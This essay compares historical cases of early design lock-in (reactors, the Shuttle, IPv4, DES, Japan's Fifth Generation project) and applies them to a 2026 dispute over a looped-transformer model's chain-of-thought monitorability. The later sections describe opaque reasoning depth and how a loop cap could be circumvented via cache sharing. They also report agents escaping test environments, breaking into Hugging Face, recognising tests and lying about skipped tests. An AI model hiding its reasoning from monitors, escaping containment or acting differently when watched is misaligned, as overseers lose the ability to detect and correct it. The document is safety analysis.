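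By then it was hard to switch to another type of reactor. Britain and France spent fifteen years trying to make gas-cooled graphite reactors the basis of the world's nuclear industry, but the last sale was to Spain in 1967. By the end of 1975, only Canada's heavy-water reactor, CANDU, survived as a potential competitor to light-water reactors, according to a book by Bupp and Derian quoted in Atomic Insights' *The History of Light Water Reactor Market Dominance*.

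Whether a better reactor was available is much less clear than some retellings suggest. *Technology lock-in accidents* (2018) asserts that light water blocked alternatives that were "both safer and more economical". Cowan's abstract reports only that people consider light water inferior. Atomic Insights' *Water vs. Gas Cooled Reactors* notes that Britain's first gas-cooled reactors had to be several times larger than a water reactor of the same output, and needed very precise graphite structures and huge pressure vessels. Their successors also had serious problems at first. Britain chose an improved gas-cooled design for its Dungeness B station in 1965, but the station produced no electricity until 1983.

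Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water* agrees with Cowan that factors largely outside the technology drove the choice of light-water reactors. That is a good reason to doubt that the best design won, but a design chosen for irrelevant reasons can still be as good as its rivals. CANDU's survival suggests that at least one alternative was workable, but it doesn't show that the United States, which had already built enrichment plants, should have chosen it.

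### The Space Shuttle

At the start of the 1970s, NASA had long experience with single-use rockets, but nobody had reused a spacecraft that had reached orbit, so estimates of what reuse would save were mostly guesses about how often the vehicle would fly. The National Space Society's *The Space Shuttle Decision* records that in 1970 Max Hunter, an engineer at Lockheed, proposed that 95 flights a year would cut the cost to about $350,000 a flight. NASA was more cautious, but according to *The Space Shuttle Program*, it still assured the White House that each shuttle could fly 100 times at an average of $7.7 million a flight.

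NASA chose the space shuttle as a single vehicle for nearly all users. It planned to launch the shuttle up to 60 times a year, carry both civilian and military satellites, and retire the country's disposable rockets, according to *Space Shuttle* (1991), a report by the US Congress's auditor, the GAO. More users meant more flights, which would make each flight cheaper. To win the Air Force's support, NASA gave the shuttle a 60-foot cargo bay and wings that would let it return to its launch site after a single orbit over the poles, but the shuttle never flew a polar mission.

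NASA had neglected the need for access to space when the shuttle couldn't fly. In January 1986 the shuttle Challenger broke up after launch, killing its crew, and the rest of the fleet stayed on the ground for over two and a half years. The investigating commission found that the nation's reliance on the shuttle had put NASA under relentless pressure to launch more often. The government then moved many satellites back to disposable rockets. GAO reported in 1991 that about 80% of the payloads once scheduled for the shuttle had moved to other rockets or been cancelled.

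Few flights also meant expensive flights. GAO's *The Content and Uses of Shuttle Cost Estimates* (1993) gives NASA's average as $413.5 million a flight, but cancelling one flight would have saved only $44.4 million. With eight flights a year, the costs that didn't depend on the number of flights come to about $2,950 million. The average cost in millions of dollars for *n* flights is then roughly

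2,950/*n* + 44

This gives an average cost per flight of $782 million at four flights a year and $229 million at 16. The real saving from flying 16 times a year would have been smaller, because NASA would have needed more staff and equipment. In 1976 NASA had expected an average of about $50 million per flight, in similar dollars. The formula reaches that figure only at hundreds of flights a year, so the early estimate was wrong about the cost of each additional flight as well as the number of flights.

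The shuttle launched nine times in 1985, its busiest year. Pielke (2011), a policy analyst who had studied the programme for two decades, put its total cost at more than $192 billion in 2010 dollars, or about $1.5 billion per launch. Managers could have seen the shortfall early, since Pielke and a colleague forecast later costs fairly well from just eight years of flights (*Total Cost of NASA's Space Shuttle Program*).

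NASA had a better choice, at least for satellites, because disposable rockets already existed. It could have kept them in production and built a smaller vehicle for astronauts. There was also reason to doubt that there would be enough cargo for 60 flights. Even between 2000 and 2009, with commercial and military customers, America's Delta rocket averaged 7.2 launches a year and its Atlas 4.4, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A graphic reminder of cost*. The Air Force was more careful than NASA and ordered ten large rockets as a backup in 1985, before the accident. But NASA's managers might reply that the White House would not have paid for a smaller shuttle with fewer users. If so, they had to overpromise to get anything approved, and better forecasting would not have solved that.

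### Internet addresses

When Vint Cerf and Robert Kahn designed the internet's basic protocol in the 1970s, they knew of only a few computer networks. In their 1974 paper, they allowed for 256 networks and called this "sufficient for the foreseeable future" (quoted in *legacy /8*, a message on a network operators' mailing list). Cerf later explained, in a comment reproduced in *IPv4 address length technical design* (2012), that they had expected perhaps two national networks in each of 128 countries. An address had 8 bits to identify the network and another 24 to identify up to 16 million computers on it, which seemed plenty when a computer was a large, expensive machine that many people shared.

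Engineers argued for a year about whether internet addresses should be 32 bits, 128 bits or variable in length. Cerf, who was running the programme for the US Defense Department, settled on 32 bits in 1977. Variable lengths would have made every packet slower to process. Each packet carries the addresses of both its sender and its receiver, so 128-bit addresses would have added 24 bytes to a header that is normally 20 bytes long, delaying each packet by about four milliseconds on the 50-kilobit lines of the time. Cerf also thought he was choosing for an experiment and that a production version would follow if it worked, a step he admitted "we sort of neglected" (Cerf, 2009, *IPv4 address size debate*).

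IPv4 later had to connect billions of cheap devices, but its 32-bit format allows only about 4.3 billion addresses. The last five blocks in the central pool went to the regional registries in early 2011 (UPI, 2011). Computerworld describes the registries running out in turn, and organisations buying and selling the addresses they already had.

The replacement, IPv6, has 128-bit addresses. Engineers published its first specification in 1995, but by 2025 only about half of Google's users connected to Google over IPv6. A computer that uses only IPv6 can't talk directly to one that uses only the old version, so operators have to run both or pay for equipment that translates between them. Operators have therefore been slow to switch, a case of what Farrell and Saloner call excess inertia. Many operators instead let a whole household or company share one public address. This postponed the shortage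 but made it harder for outside computers to connect directly to those inside.

Using 64-bit addresses instead of 32-bit ones would probably have been a better choice. It would have added only 8 bytes to each packet and provided over four billion times as many addresses. Ruizendaal (2019), in *When did "32" bits for IP register as "not enough"?*, quotes a participant who suggested this to Cerf in about 1980. Cerf answered that it would be too disruptive. Ruizendaal suspects it would have caused about as much trouble as a change that engineers made in 1981. The network-wide switch to TCP/IP did not happen until 1983, so for a few years moving to 64 bits would have been fairly easy, though few people then had any reason to think they needed it.

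### The Data Encryption Standard

In 1977 the US government adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher based on work at IBM, to protect unclassified data. Its designers knew that someone could always break it by trying every key, and that computers were getting cheaper. DES used a 56-bit key, which gives about 72 quadrillion possible keys, although an earlier IBM cipher had used 128 bits. A Senate committee later found that the National Security Agency, which both protects American communications and reads foreign ones, had convinced IBM that a shorter key was enough.

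The cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman objected at once. They estimated that a $20 million machine could find a key in about a day, although defenders of the standard disputed the price. In 1993 Michael Wiener of Bell Northern Research published a practical design for such a machine, as O'Reilly's *The EFS DES-Cracker* notes. The government reviewed DES every five years, as planned, but renewed it in 1983, 1988 and 1993. Scheduled reviews do little good when the reviewers have no replacement ready or prefer to keep the existing standard.

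The need for DES to resist a cheap, dedicated machine became impossible to ignore in July 1998. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, had built one for less than $250,000 in under a year. EFF announced that the machine had tested over 88 billion keys a second and found the right one in 56 hours. The search was slightly lucky, since it covered only about a quarter of the possible keys. *The Current State of DES* (Dr. Dobb's Journal, 1998) put the machine's average search time at 4.5 days and added that cryptographers had said for years that the key was too short.

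Owners could strengthen some systems by applying DES three times with different keys, but this slowed encryption. Other owners had DES built into equipment or protocols and couldn't easily replace it. The government chose a successor in an open competition and withdrew DES in 2005. Yet in 2012, according to WordDisk's *Deep Crack*, researchers released a tool that broke a login protocol by recovering its DES keys in about 24 hours.

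A longer key was available in 1977. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. If the price of computing halves every 18 months, each bit adds about 18 months of protection against someone who tries every key, and another 24 bits would have added about 36 years. Agencies that wanted to read other people's messages may have seen that extra protection as a disadvantage, so the choice may have reflected a disagreement about values as well as a poor forecast.

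Engineers have since made ciphers easier to replace. A browser and a secure website agree on a cipher that both support when they connect, much as an application and a tool agree on a version of MCP. But old options can remain in use long after they become unsafe. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could force some connections to use weak keys, which software still supported because of American export rules from the 1990s. The next version of the web's security protocol removed many old options. A company that makes a safeguard replaceable should also decide when to switch off the old one.

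### Japan's Fifth Generation project

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project in 1982, when some of the most promising AI programs worked by applying rules supplied by experts. Nobody knew whether this approach would scale, or how computers should be built to support it. The project's institute, ICOT, decided that the central job of future computers would be logical inference, deriving new facts from stored ones. ICOT's *Aim of the Project* explains that the institute adopted logic programming, in which a programmer states facts and rules and the computer works out what follows, and combined it with parallel processing.

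ICOT built special machines for this purpose, including one with 512 processors. Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, puts the investment at ¥54.15 billion ($416.54 million) and the staff at around 100 young engineers.

But most people wanted programs that ran on the computers they already had, and those computers were improving fast. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, observed that by the time a specialised machine was ready, general-purpose machines had improved enough to cancel its advantage. Suppose a specialised machine takes five years to build and will be ten times as fast as today's ordinary computers. If ordinary computers double in speed every 18 months, they will match it by then. If they double every three years, the specialised machine will still be about three times as fast as they are when it is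 finished.

Japan's Fifth Generation computer project was easier to abandon than a network of power stations. KubeDojo's *The Japanese Threat* recounts that engineers adapted the project's programming language to ordinary Unix computers after its main phase ended, and that ICOT, the institute that ran the project, closed in March 1995. Most of the software could be moved to other computers, but there was no market for the machines built for it.

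ICOT judged that the project had achieved its initial goal and described its prototype as the world's fastest computer system for processing knowledge. That may well be true, but ICOT had chosen this kind of computing itself, and a machine could be fast at it without being useful to many people. Bibel was also positive. He praised the gains from parallel processing and still expected proper tests to show that special hardware helps logic programs.

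ICOT could have developed the language on ordinary computers first and built special machines only when it knew which programs people wanted to run. That would have been better, since the trend in ordinary computers was well known in 1982. It still would not have led ICOT to today's AI, because few people then expected systems that learn from large amounts of data to overtake systems that follow written rules.

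### The Bitter Lesson and the Hardware Lottery

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) suggests one explanation for why designs fixed too early fail. It argues that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that use growing computation have far outperformed methods that build in human knowledge. Researchers tend to work as if the available computation were fixed, so they build in what they know about a problem to get a quick improvement. Then computation becomes far cheaper, and a simpler method overtakes theirs.

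On this view, the Fifth Generation project went wrong mainly by relying on knowledge that people had to write down. Its special hardware was a smaller mistake. In Sutton's chess example, the program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 also used special hardware, but for massive search, which benefits from every increase in speed.

Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, warns against inferring too much from which research ideas succeed, because an idea can succeed by suiting the hardware and software of its day even if another idea is better. The usual method for training neural networks was well known by 1986, but neural networks took over image recognition only after 2012, when researchers trained them on graphics chips designed largely for video games. Someone who judged neural networks by their results in 1995 would have underrated them. Logic programming may have been unlucky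 in the same way, although people did build hardware for it.

The essays largely agree about the past but make different recommendations. Sutton's argument favours whichever design improves most as computation grows. Hooker's gives reason to ask whether competing designs had a fair test, and she adds that specialised chips make it increasingly costly to pursue designs they don't suit. For example, if Design A outperforms Design B on chips built for models that reason in text, some of A's lead may come from the chips. The company could check by estimating how each design would perform on hardware built for it.

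Sutton's lesson also has limits that nobody has established. DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, asks which problems it holds for and what would work on the others. The lesson is about which methods perform best, so it gives no direct guidance on a requirement such as readable records, which overseers may want even if the records make a model slower. Custom chips make sense when a method has been stable for years and the company will use the chips heavily. Before then, they are another commitment that takes years to reverse.

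### The internet's core protocol

The protocol with the short addresses also contains an early choice that worked well. In about 1977 its designers split it into two protocols. The Internet Protocol (IP) tries to pass each packet towards its destination, but does not guarantee that packets will arrive or stay in order. TCP runs on the computers at each end and has missing packets sent again. Resending suits a file, which needs every piece, but not a phone call, where late sound is useless. Because the designers left guaranteed delivery out of IP, other engineers could build phone calls, the web and streamed video without asking network operators to change IP.

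In *Tussle in Cyberspace* (2002), Clark, Wroclawski and colleagues drew on this experience to propose principles for a network whose users want incompatible things. They called the contest between such users a "tussle", as when an employer blocks certain traffic and its staff look for ways round the block. They warned that "rigid designs will be broken" and advised engineers to design for variation in outcome, so that the result can differ from place to place and people can pursue their disagreements without breaking the system.

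A developer could let each customer choose how long to keep records of a model's reasoning. A hospital might keep them for ten years, while a game studio might delete them the same day. Customer choice is less suitable for protections that other people depend on. If customers could switch off the checks that stop an agent from attacking outside computers, some would, and other people would be harmed. The Internet Governance Project, an academic research group, reads Clark as saying that designers can favor one side in such contests but can't determine the outcome.

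The minimal core also had drawbacks. It doesn't check that a packet's stated sender is genuine, so attackers can flood a website with traffic while hiding where it comes from. Later engineers had to add most security at the edges. The core has also become extremely hard to change, as the slow move to IPv6 shows. It lasted because it required little of the applications and networks that used it, whereas the address length set a fixed limit that a growing network was bound to approach.

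### Comparing the cases

In this table, warning time is roughly the time from the first credible sign of trouble to when the trouble became serious or the programme ended.

| Choice | Reversibility | Warning time | Who bore the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light-water reactors | Poor once fuel suppliers, regulators and utilities had adapted to them | About 12 years from the 1967 cooling report to Three Mile Island | Electricity customers, taxpayers and people living nearby |
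| Space Shuttle | Poor for astronauts; a few years to move satellites back to rockets | A few years before Challenger; about 20 before the last flight | Taxpayers, satellite owners and the crews |
| 32-bit addresses | Fairly good until 1983, then poor | About 20 years, from forecasts in the early 1990s | Network operators and newcomers who had to buy addresses |
| 56-bit DES key | Good where software could change ciphers, poor where DES was built in | 21 years | Equipment owners and people whose data was exposed |
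| Fifth Generation machines | Good for software, poor for hardware | Several years, as ordinary computers improved | Japanese taxpayers and the companies that lent staff |
| Minimal internet core | Poor | Some abuse was foreseeable, but its scale was not | Website owners and users who faced attacks |

Most of these warnings left much more time to respond than an AI company could expect if capabilities double every few months. People still responded late, often because no replacement was ready or because those who received the warning would not suffer the consequences of ignoring it. A prepared alternative and a named person with the authority to switch to it would probably have helped more than earlier notice.

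The people who made these choices also avoided many of the consequences. NASA's planners in 1972 were not among the crews who flew in the 1980s, and Cerf's programme had little reason to consider what operators would spend 40 years later. A company that calculates regret only from its own scores can also overlook the effects on other people. It should separately measure the harm and expense to customers and the public, even if it can only estimate them roughly.

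In some cases, a few more bytes in an address or bits in a key would have added very little overhead and avoided decades of work. The shuttle had no such fix, because its economics depended on how often it flew, and NASA couldn't add a margin to that. An AI developer should therefore look first for fixed numbers in its interfaces, such as the maximum size of an audit record, where a generous limit adds almost no overhead.

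### The limits of historical comparison

Writers cover failures more than successes, which makes early choices look riskier than they are. Suppose engineers fix 100 designs early and ten fail badly. If historians write about eight of the failures but only five of the 90 successes, a reader of those 13 cases will conclude that about 62% of early choices fail, when the real figure is 10%. Ethernet, a common way to connect computers within a building, has used 48-bit hardware addresses since 1980 without running out, but hardly anyone writes about that decision.

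Nobody ran the alternatives at full scale. The world has decades of experience with hundreds of light-water reactors and far less with their rivals, so people compare the known faults of light-water reactors with the hoped-for benefits of other designs. Widespread use of gas-cooled reactors would have brought its own accidents and overspending. This problem applies much less to a longer DES key, because anyone can calculate how many more keys an attacker would have to try.

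Hindsight also makes a requirement look more foreseeable than it was. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of obscure historical events, such as an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas, and told different groups different outcomes, or none. People who were told an outcome tended to rate it as more likely than people who were told none did. Knowing that the internet reached billions of phones makes it hard to judge Cerf's choice as it looked in 1977.

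A partial remedy for hindsight is to look for objections that people made at the time. Diffie and Hellman, for example, criticised the DES key in the year the government adopted it. But nearly every design draws objections, and most turn out to be wrong or unimportant. Engineers in the 1970s also argued for variable-length addresses, which might have slowed every packet for years. A fair test of foresight would have to count the wrong and unimportant objections too, but few people keep records of them.

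## A current case: how much reasoning a model should do out of sight

Nobody can yet judge latent reasoning in hindsight. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and journalists reported that part of the model runs in loops, much like the hypothetical Design C. Safety researchers were alarmed and OpenAI defended its choice. They still disagree about how much the design reduces oversight.

### How a looped transformer works

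Most language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a long list of numbers and passes the list up through a stack of layers. Each layer does arithmetic on the list and can use what the model computed for earlier tokens. At the top, the model picks the next token, adds it to the text and starts again from the bottom.

Information in a model can move up through the layers or across to later tokens, but it can get from the top layer back to the bottom only as a written token. If a problem takes more steps in sequence than the layers can do in one pass, the model has to write down intermediate results. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) uses this to argue that models have to think out loud on hard tasks. For example, a sophisticated cyberattack takes a lot of planning, so a model attempting one would probably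 have to do some of the planning in text.

A looped transformer sends the list of numbers through some of its layers several times before it picks a token. For example, a developer could replace a 120-layer model with 60 layers that run twice. Both versions do 120 layers of work in sequence, but the looped one stores half as many layers. If the developer ran the 60 layers four times, the model would do 240 layers of work per token and still store only 60.

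Each loop takes about as much arithmetic as the first pass, so looping mainly saves memory. It reduces total computation only if a smaller looped model can match a larger ordinary one, or if the model can write less. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model* (Kahn, 2026) reports that studies have found savings of 50% to 90% in computing power for the same performance, but it doesn't name them. A company should measure the saving on its own tasks before it gives up any oversight.

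A looped transformer produces a token after each set of loops, so it can still write an ordinary chain of thought, though it may do more of its reasoning between tokens. Kahn also writes that a looped model's final answer is its only readable output, but that describes a more extreme design, such as COCONUT, which researchers at Meta published in 2024. COCONUT feeds its final list of numbers straight back into the bottom of the stack, so it could reason for a thousand steps without writing a word.

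### The dispute over Astra

Korbak and colleagues asked developers to consider how their design and training decisions would affect monitorability. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, was a co-author. In January 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own safety body, made a similar appeal in its *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026). It warned that future development choices could easily destroy the ability to monitor models through their chain of thought, and recommended that companies publish standard tests of monitorability.

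In the week of Astra's release, the technology publication The Information reported that the model uses "recurrent depth", another name for looping. Kahn collected the reactions. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to have crossed one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, called the technique "potentially reckless". He noted that investigators had relied on the agents' chains of thought to work out what happened at Hugging Face in July. Several experts worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further.

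Pachocki and his colleagues replied that OpenAI had limited the looping so that the model's reasoning stayed legible. Pachocki added that the computational depth of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He expected monitoring to become harder even without changes in architecture, and said OpenAI was working on ways to strengthen it.

OpenAI's own tests partly supported the critics by showing that Astra's chain of thought was substantially less monitorable than those of the company's earlier models. That doesn't prove the loops were responsible, because a new model differs from its predecessors in many ways. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the safety organisation Redwood Research, says that the cause is unclear but that the public evidence is consistent with greater depth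 being a significant factor. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that Astra's successor is even harder to monitor in some tests.

### Opaque serial depth

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) had already given the idea behind Pachocki's "factor of two" a precise definition. Their paper, *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, defines a model's opaque serial depth as the length of the longest chain of computation that passes through no readable step.

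To calculate it, they break the model's arithmetic into simple operations on one or two numbers and count how many have to happen one after another. Operations that can happen at the same time count as one step. For example, adding eight numbers takes seven additions but only three steps, because one can add the numbers in four pairs, then the four results in two pairs, then the last two results. Adding *n* numbers this way takes about log₂ *n* steps, so a model can become much wider without becoming much deeper.

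The depth count restarts at every readable step. An ordinary transformer writes a readable token after each pass, so its depth is that of a single pass, however much it writes. For Google's Gemma 3 models, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated depths of at most 4,490 for the 1-billion-parameter model and 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter one. If a model reasons in unreadable internal states, the depth of one pass is multiplied by the number of reasoning steps. If it can also save those states in a permanent memory, work on them later and save them again, the architecture by itself sets no limit on depth.

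Sheffield and colleagues count operations slightly differently and give an approximate formula for a standard transformer:

depth ≈ *L* × (4⌈log₂ *d*⌉ + ⌈log₂ *S*⌉ + 17)

Here *L* is the number of layers, *d* is the length of the list of numbers for each token, and *S* is the number of tokens in the text. The brackets mean rounding up. Take a made-up model with 60 layers, a list of 8,192 numbers (2¹³) and a text of 131,072 tokens (2¹⁷). Its depth is

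60 × (4 × 13 + 17 + 17) = 60 × 86 = 5,160

The table gives the depth after various changes to this model.

| Change | Depth |
|---|---|
| None | 5,160 |
| Text twice as long | 5,220 |
| List of numbers twice as long | 5,400 |
| All 60 layers run twice per token | 10,320 |
| 120 different layers, each run once | 10,320 |
| 40 layers run once and 20 run four times | 10,320 |
| 1,000 steps of reasoning in internal states | 5,160,000 |

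Developers have mostly given models more sequential reasoning by letting them write more, and the depth of open models has grown slowly. Sheffield and colleagues found no open model with a chain of thought deeper than 17,000, and they estimate that doubling the depth by looping would add as much as years of ordinary growth.

Pachocki's figure is also consistent with a larger jump than a doubling. If GPT-4 had a depth of 100 in some unit and the model before Astra had 70, Astra could have a depth of 200, nearly three times its predecessor's, and still be within a factor of two of GPT-4. Sheffield and colleagues think a twofold or threefold increase is possible. But if OpenAI counted depth in roughly the same way, its figure rules out anything like the last row of the table. In that case, Astra would be a version of Design C, and critics who describe it as a model that thinks entirely in private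 would be wrong.

### Why measure before training

A company can test monitorability directly only after it has trained a model and paid for the architecture, but it can calculate depth from the plans. Brown-Cohen and colleagues published a free program that does this in a few seconds, compared with several hours by hand. Its answers for the Gemma 3 models were about 28% too high. Managers could use it to compare Designs A, B and C in an afternoon and give the engineers a depth limit before any work starts.

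This works only if people can tell from the plans which steps are readable. Sheffield and colleagues count a step as readable if it meets three conditions. The model must have first learned to produce such steps by imitating material that people understand, such as text or computer code, it must still choose from essentially the same set of tokens, and developers must not have altered it to treat those tokens as another kind of data. A model that invents its own symbols fails the second condition, so its reasoning in those symbols counts towards its depth.

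However, the measure doesn't reflect most of what happens in later training. If reinforcement learning gradually turns a model's written reasoning into gibberish, the model's depth stays the same. Low depth means that long reasoning has to pass through the text, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone can understand the text. A company could also train a shallow model on the output of a deep one, and Sheffield and colleagues warn that the shallow model might pick up dangerous skills that it couldn't have learned alone.

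Depth can also exaggerate the problem. The Chinese open model DeepSeek-V4-Pro has a high figure because it does some long sequences of operations that each take very little compute. Sheffield and colleagues regard this as a flaw in their definition. They think Kimi-K3, another open model with a high figure, deserves some real concern.

A limit on loops is less reliable than a limit on depth. MBaert (2026), in *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth*, gives an example involving the cache, where a transformer stores earlier results for later tokens to use. Suppose a model runs ten loops per token but, to save memory, has cache space for only five. The sixth loop then overwrites the first, and the next token can use the result of the sixth loop during its own first loop. The hidden chain can grow by about five loops with every token, so after 1,000 tokens it could be about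 5,000 loops long, although no token gets more than ten. A company could therefore truthfully announce a cap of ten loops per token that did very little to limit hidden reasoning.

### What monitorability costs

OpenAI studied this trade-off before the dispute began. Its *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* introduced a set of tests in December 2025, and *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the full results. Most of the models tested were fairly but not perfectly monitorable, and longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. A company can therefore sometimes replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons at length, getting similar answers and more informative reasoning but using more computation.

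Suppose the large model uses 2 units of computation per word and writes 1,000 words, while the small one uses 1 unit per word and writes 3,000. The small model then uses 3,000 units instead of 2,000, or 50% more. Suppose also that the extra computation costs one cent per task, and that overseers catch 90% of serious misbehaviour with the small model and 80% with the large one. If one task in 10,000 involves serious misbehaviour, 100,000 tasks include ten cases, and the small model lets overseers catch one more of them for $1,000. That is very cheap for catching another break-in at Hugging Face, but expensive for catching an agent that merely skipped a test and lied about it.

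Guan and Wang's team also found that overseers learn more if they ask the model follow-up questions and read its reasoning as it replies. This takes little extra work if they do it only for suspicious cases, though a model that hid something the first time might hide it again.

### Why monitorability falls

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) uses two indirect measures of monitorability. One is how well a model can solve problems without writing any reasoning. The other is controllability, which is roughly how far a model can shape what it writes in its reasoning. A high value on either suggests that overseers can rely less on the written reasoning.

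Models that predicted text better after their first stage of training also solved problems better without written reasoning, and some architecture changes improved this ability too. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase controllability. OpenAI concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their chains of thought.

This supports Pachocki's claim that monitorability would fall even without new architectures, though he is one of the study's senior authors, so he was partly checking his own prediction. But the study lists architecture among the causes, which makes it hard to argue that loops don't matter. OpenAI acknowledges that the measures are imperfect. According to Inc. Russia, a business news site, in some tests models with more control over their reasoning were no better at escaping monitors.

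If monitorability will decline anyway, a company that refuses loops gains time rather than permanent safety. Suppose overseers can catch 90% of planted faults from the text today, the share falls by 5 points with each generation of models, and the text stops being worth reading at 60%. Without loops, the company has six generations to find other methods. If loops immediately lower the share by another 15 points, it has three. The three extra generations are valuable if researchers are likely to use them well, and Sheffield and colleagues suspect that ways of keeping written reasoning honest will be easier to find while depth is low.

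### What the company can and can't undo

OpenAI could spend some months and a good deal of money training its next model without loops, but its rivals would still know that the technique works. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project told Pachocki that others might go further even if OpenAI didn't. Kahn mentions that rivals have another reason to try, because hidden reasoning makes it harder for competitors to copy a model by training on its output. Researchers had described looped transformers in public by 2025, so rivals might have adopted them without OpenAI's example. Still, a company that considers only its own retraining costs will underestimate how irreversible the step is.

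The two sides also expect different things of the next five years, so they could agree on every fact about Astra and still disagree. The critics fear future 2, in which somebody needs a readable record after a serious incident and there isn't one. A company whose customers complain about their AI bills fears future 1, in which the cheapest model wins. Pachocki's prediction is closer to future 3. If the text will soon reveal little under any architecture, a company that pays extra for it is wasting its money.

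A cap on depth partly protects against future 2, but the company has to measure it from a fixed point. If each model can be twice as deep as the last, depth can grow eightfold in three generations without any single step looking dramatic. A limit of twice GPT-4's depth would stay the same for every later model. Pachocki used GPT-4 as his reference, which is a good start, but he was describing OpenAI's present models and didn't promise anything about later ones.

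A readable fallback would be a second model that reasons in text without loops. Suppose it costs $50 million a year to maintain, and a company without one would lose $500 million in sales while it retrained. The fallback is worth the money if the chance of needing it in any year is above 10%. The company could also use it every day for the riskiest work. If 5% of tasks go to the readable model and each costs 50% more, the average cost of a task rises by 2.5%. However, someone has to recognise the risky tasks beforehand, and an agent's work can become risky halfway through.

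### Signposts

The company can check depth before training and monitorability afterwards. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, April 2026) released most of OpenAI's test data and the code for its score, g-mean². This score is the share of bad cases that a monitor flags multiplied by the share of harmless cases that it clears. A monitor that flags 90% of the bad cases and clears 80% of the harmless ones scores 72%, and one that flags everything scores zero. Because the tests are public, developers will have to keep them out of the training data, or the score will no longer be a reliable measure of monitorability.

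Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) suggests comparing a model's gains with and without written reasoning as another signpost. Suppose ability without written reasoning has usually risen by 1 point for every 2 points of general ability. If it rises by 3 points for every 2 with a new architecture, the model is getting better mostly at reasoning that overseers can't read. The company can check this on a small version and stop before spending much.

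One reasonable trigger would be a 10-point fall in the monitorability score between two models. The company could then take the new model off tasks with access to outside computers within a day, and keep it off them until other checks are ready.

### Redwood's disclosure proposal

Outsiders had to argue about Astra on the basis of a news report and a sentence on social media. Redwood's proposal asks companies to make three kinds of information public:

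- The approximate depth of all their models that are at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier, including internal prototypes.
- Their evidence about how monitorable those models are, which outside experts would review about every six months with access to the full results.
- A policy that explains which architectures they consider risky, what evidence would change their minds, and how they weigh performance against monitorability.

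Redwood also wants companies to say whether their agents exchange internal states with each other, because depth doesn't fully capture that. Companies could report depth as a multiple of that of a well-known open model, which would reveal little about the design. The outside reviewers could interview employees instead of examining the architecture, and employees would also have a way to report false claims privately.

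This depends on employees feeling free to talk, which soon became harder to assume. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, the 2025 position paper's first two authors. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* reports that the three had raised concerns about monitorability. OpenAI says that they mishandled sensitive information and that it didn't dismiss them for raising safety concerns. The researchers dispute its account. Whoever is right, other employees may now hesitate to speak to an outside reviewer, so a company that adopts Redwood's scheme should give them written permission to do so.

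The proposal would also require companies to reveal some commercial secrets, as Redwood admits. Rivals might infer from a sudden jump in reported depth that a company had made loops work, which could speed up the imitation that critics fear. The proposal still seems worth adopting, because it standardises a measurement without restricting how models are designed, and The Information's report shows that such secrets soon get out anyway.

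### Adopting loops

A company that wants to use loops freely can point out that the text is only one of its safeguards. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes OpenAI's other layers, including probes that look for patterns in a model's internal activity and reviewer models that examine its tool use. When OpenAI replayed the records of the Hugging Face incident with this system switched on, the system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their test environment and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. When another model reached the internet during training in September, the system detected it within 15 minutes.

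The company could add that loops make models cheaper for everyone, and that monitorability will fall regardless. *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026) raises the possibility that models are getting safer as they get harder to monitor. That would fit Astra's good behaviour in OpenAI's test of cheating.

These are good arguments for building more safeguards, but weaker ones for giving up written reasoning. The reviewer models read the agents' reasoning as well as their actions, so the layers partly depend on that reasoning. The replay used an incident that OpenAI had already studied. The good behaviour is also hard to interpret, since Zvi reports that Astra was already very good at recognising tests and its successor shows more signs of doing so. A model may behave well because it has good values or because it knows that people are watching, and its written reasoning is one of the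 few places where an overseer might be able to tell which.

### Refusing them

Someone who would refuse loops altogether can argue that a simple rule is easier to keep than a cap, which engineers can raise a little at a time. If rivals copy loops, the harm may be permanent, whereas reasoning in text only costs more money, and computing gets cheaper every year. Waiting also lets researchers study loops in small models while the most capable ones stay readable.

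The rule doesn't consistently limit depth, though. It would forbid a model that runs 60 layers twice but allow one with 120 different layers, which has the same depth, or even one with 240. If the purpose is to keep long reasoning in the text, the rule should cap depth instead. Refusal by one careful company may also achieve little if less careful rivals win its customers. The argument for refusing is much stronger for designs like COCONUT, whose depth grows with every step of reasoning, because no reasonable cap would allow them to work as intended.

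### Capping them

A cap on depth lets a company collect some of the savings while keeping most long reasoning where people can read it. The company would also have less to undo if the written reasoning turns out to matter more than expected. The main objection is that nobody knows at what depth the danger begins. Monitorability might fall smoothly as depth increases, or it might stay high until a model is deep enough to plan an entire attack between two words. A limit of twice GPT-4's depth is a convenient round number, but no experiment shows that it is safe.

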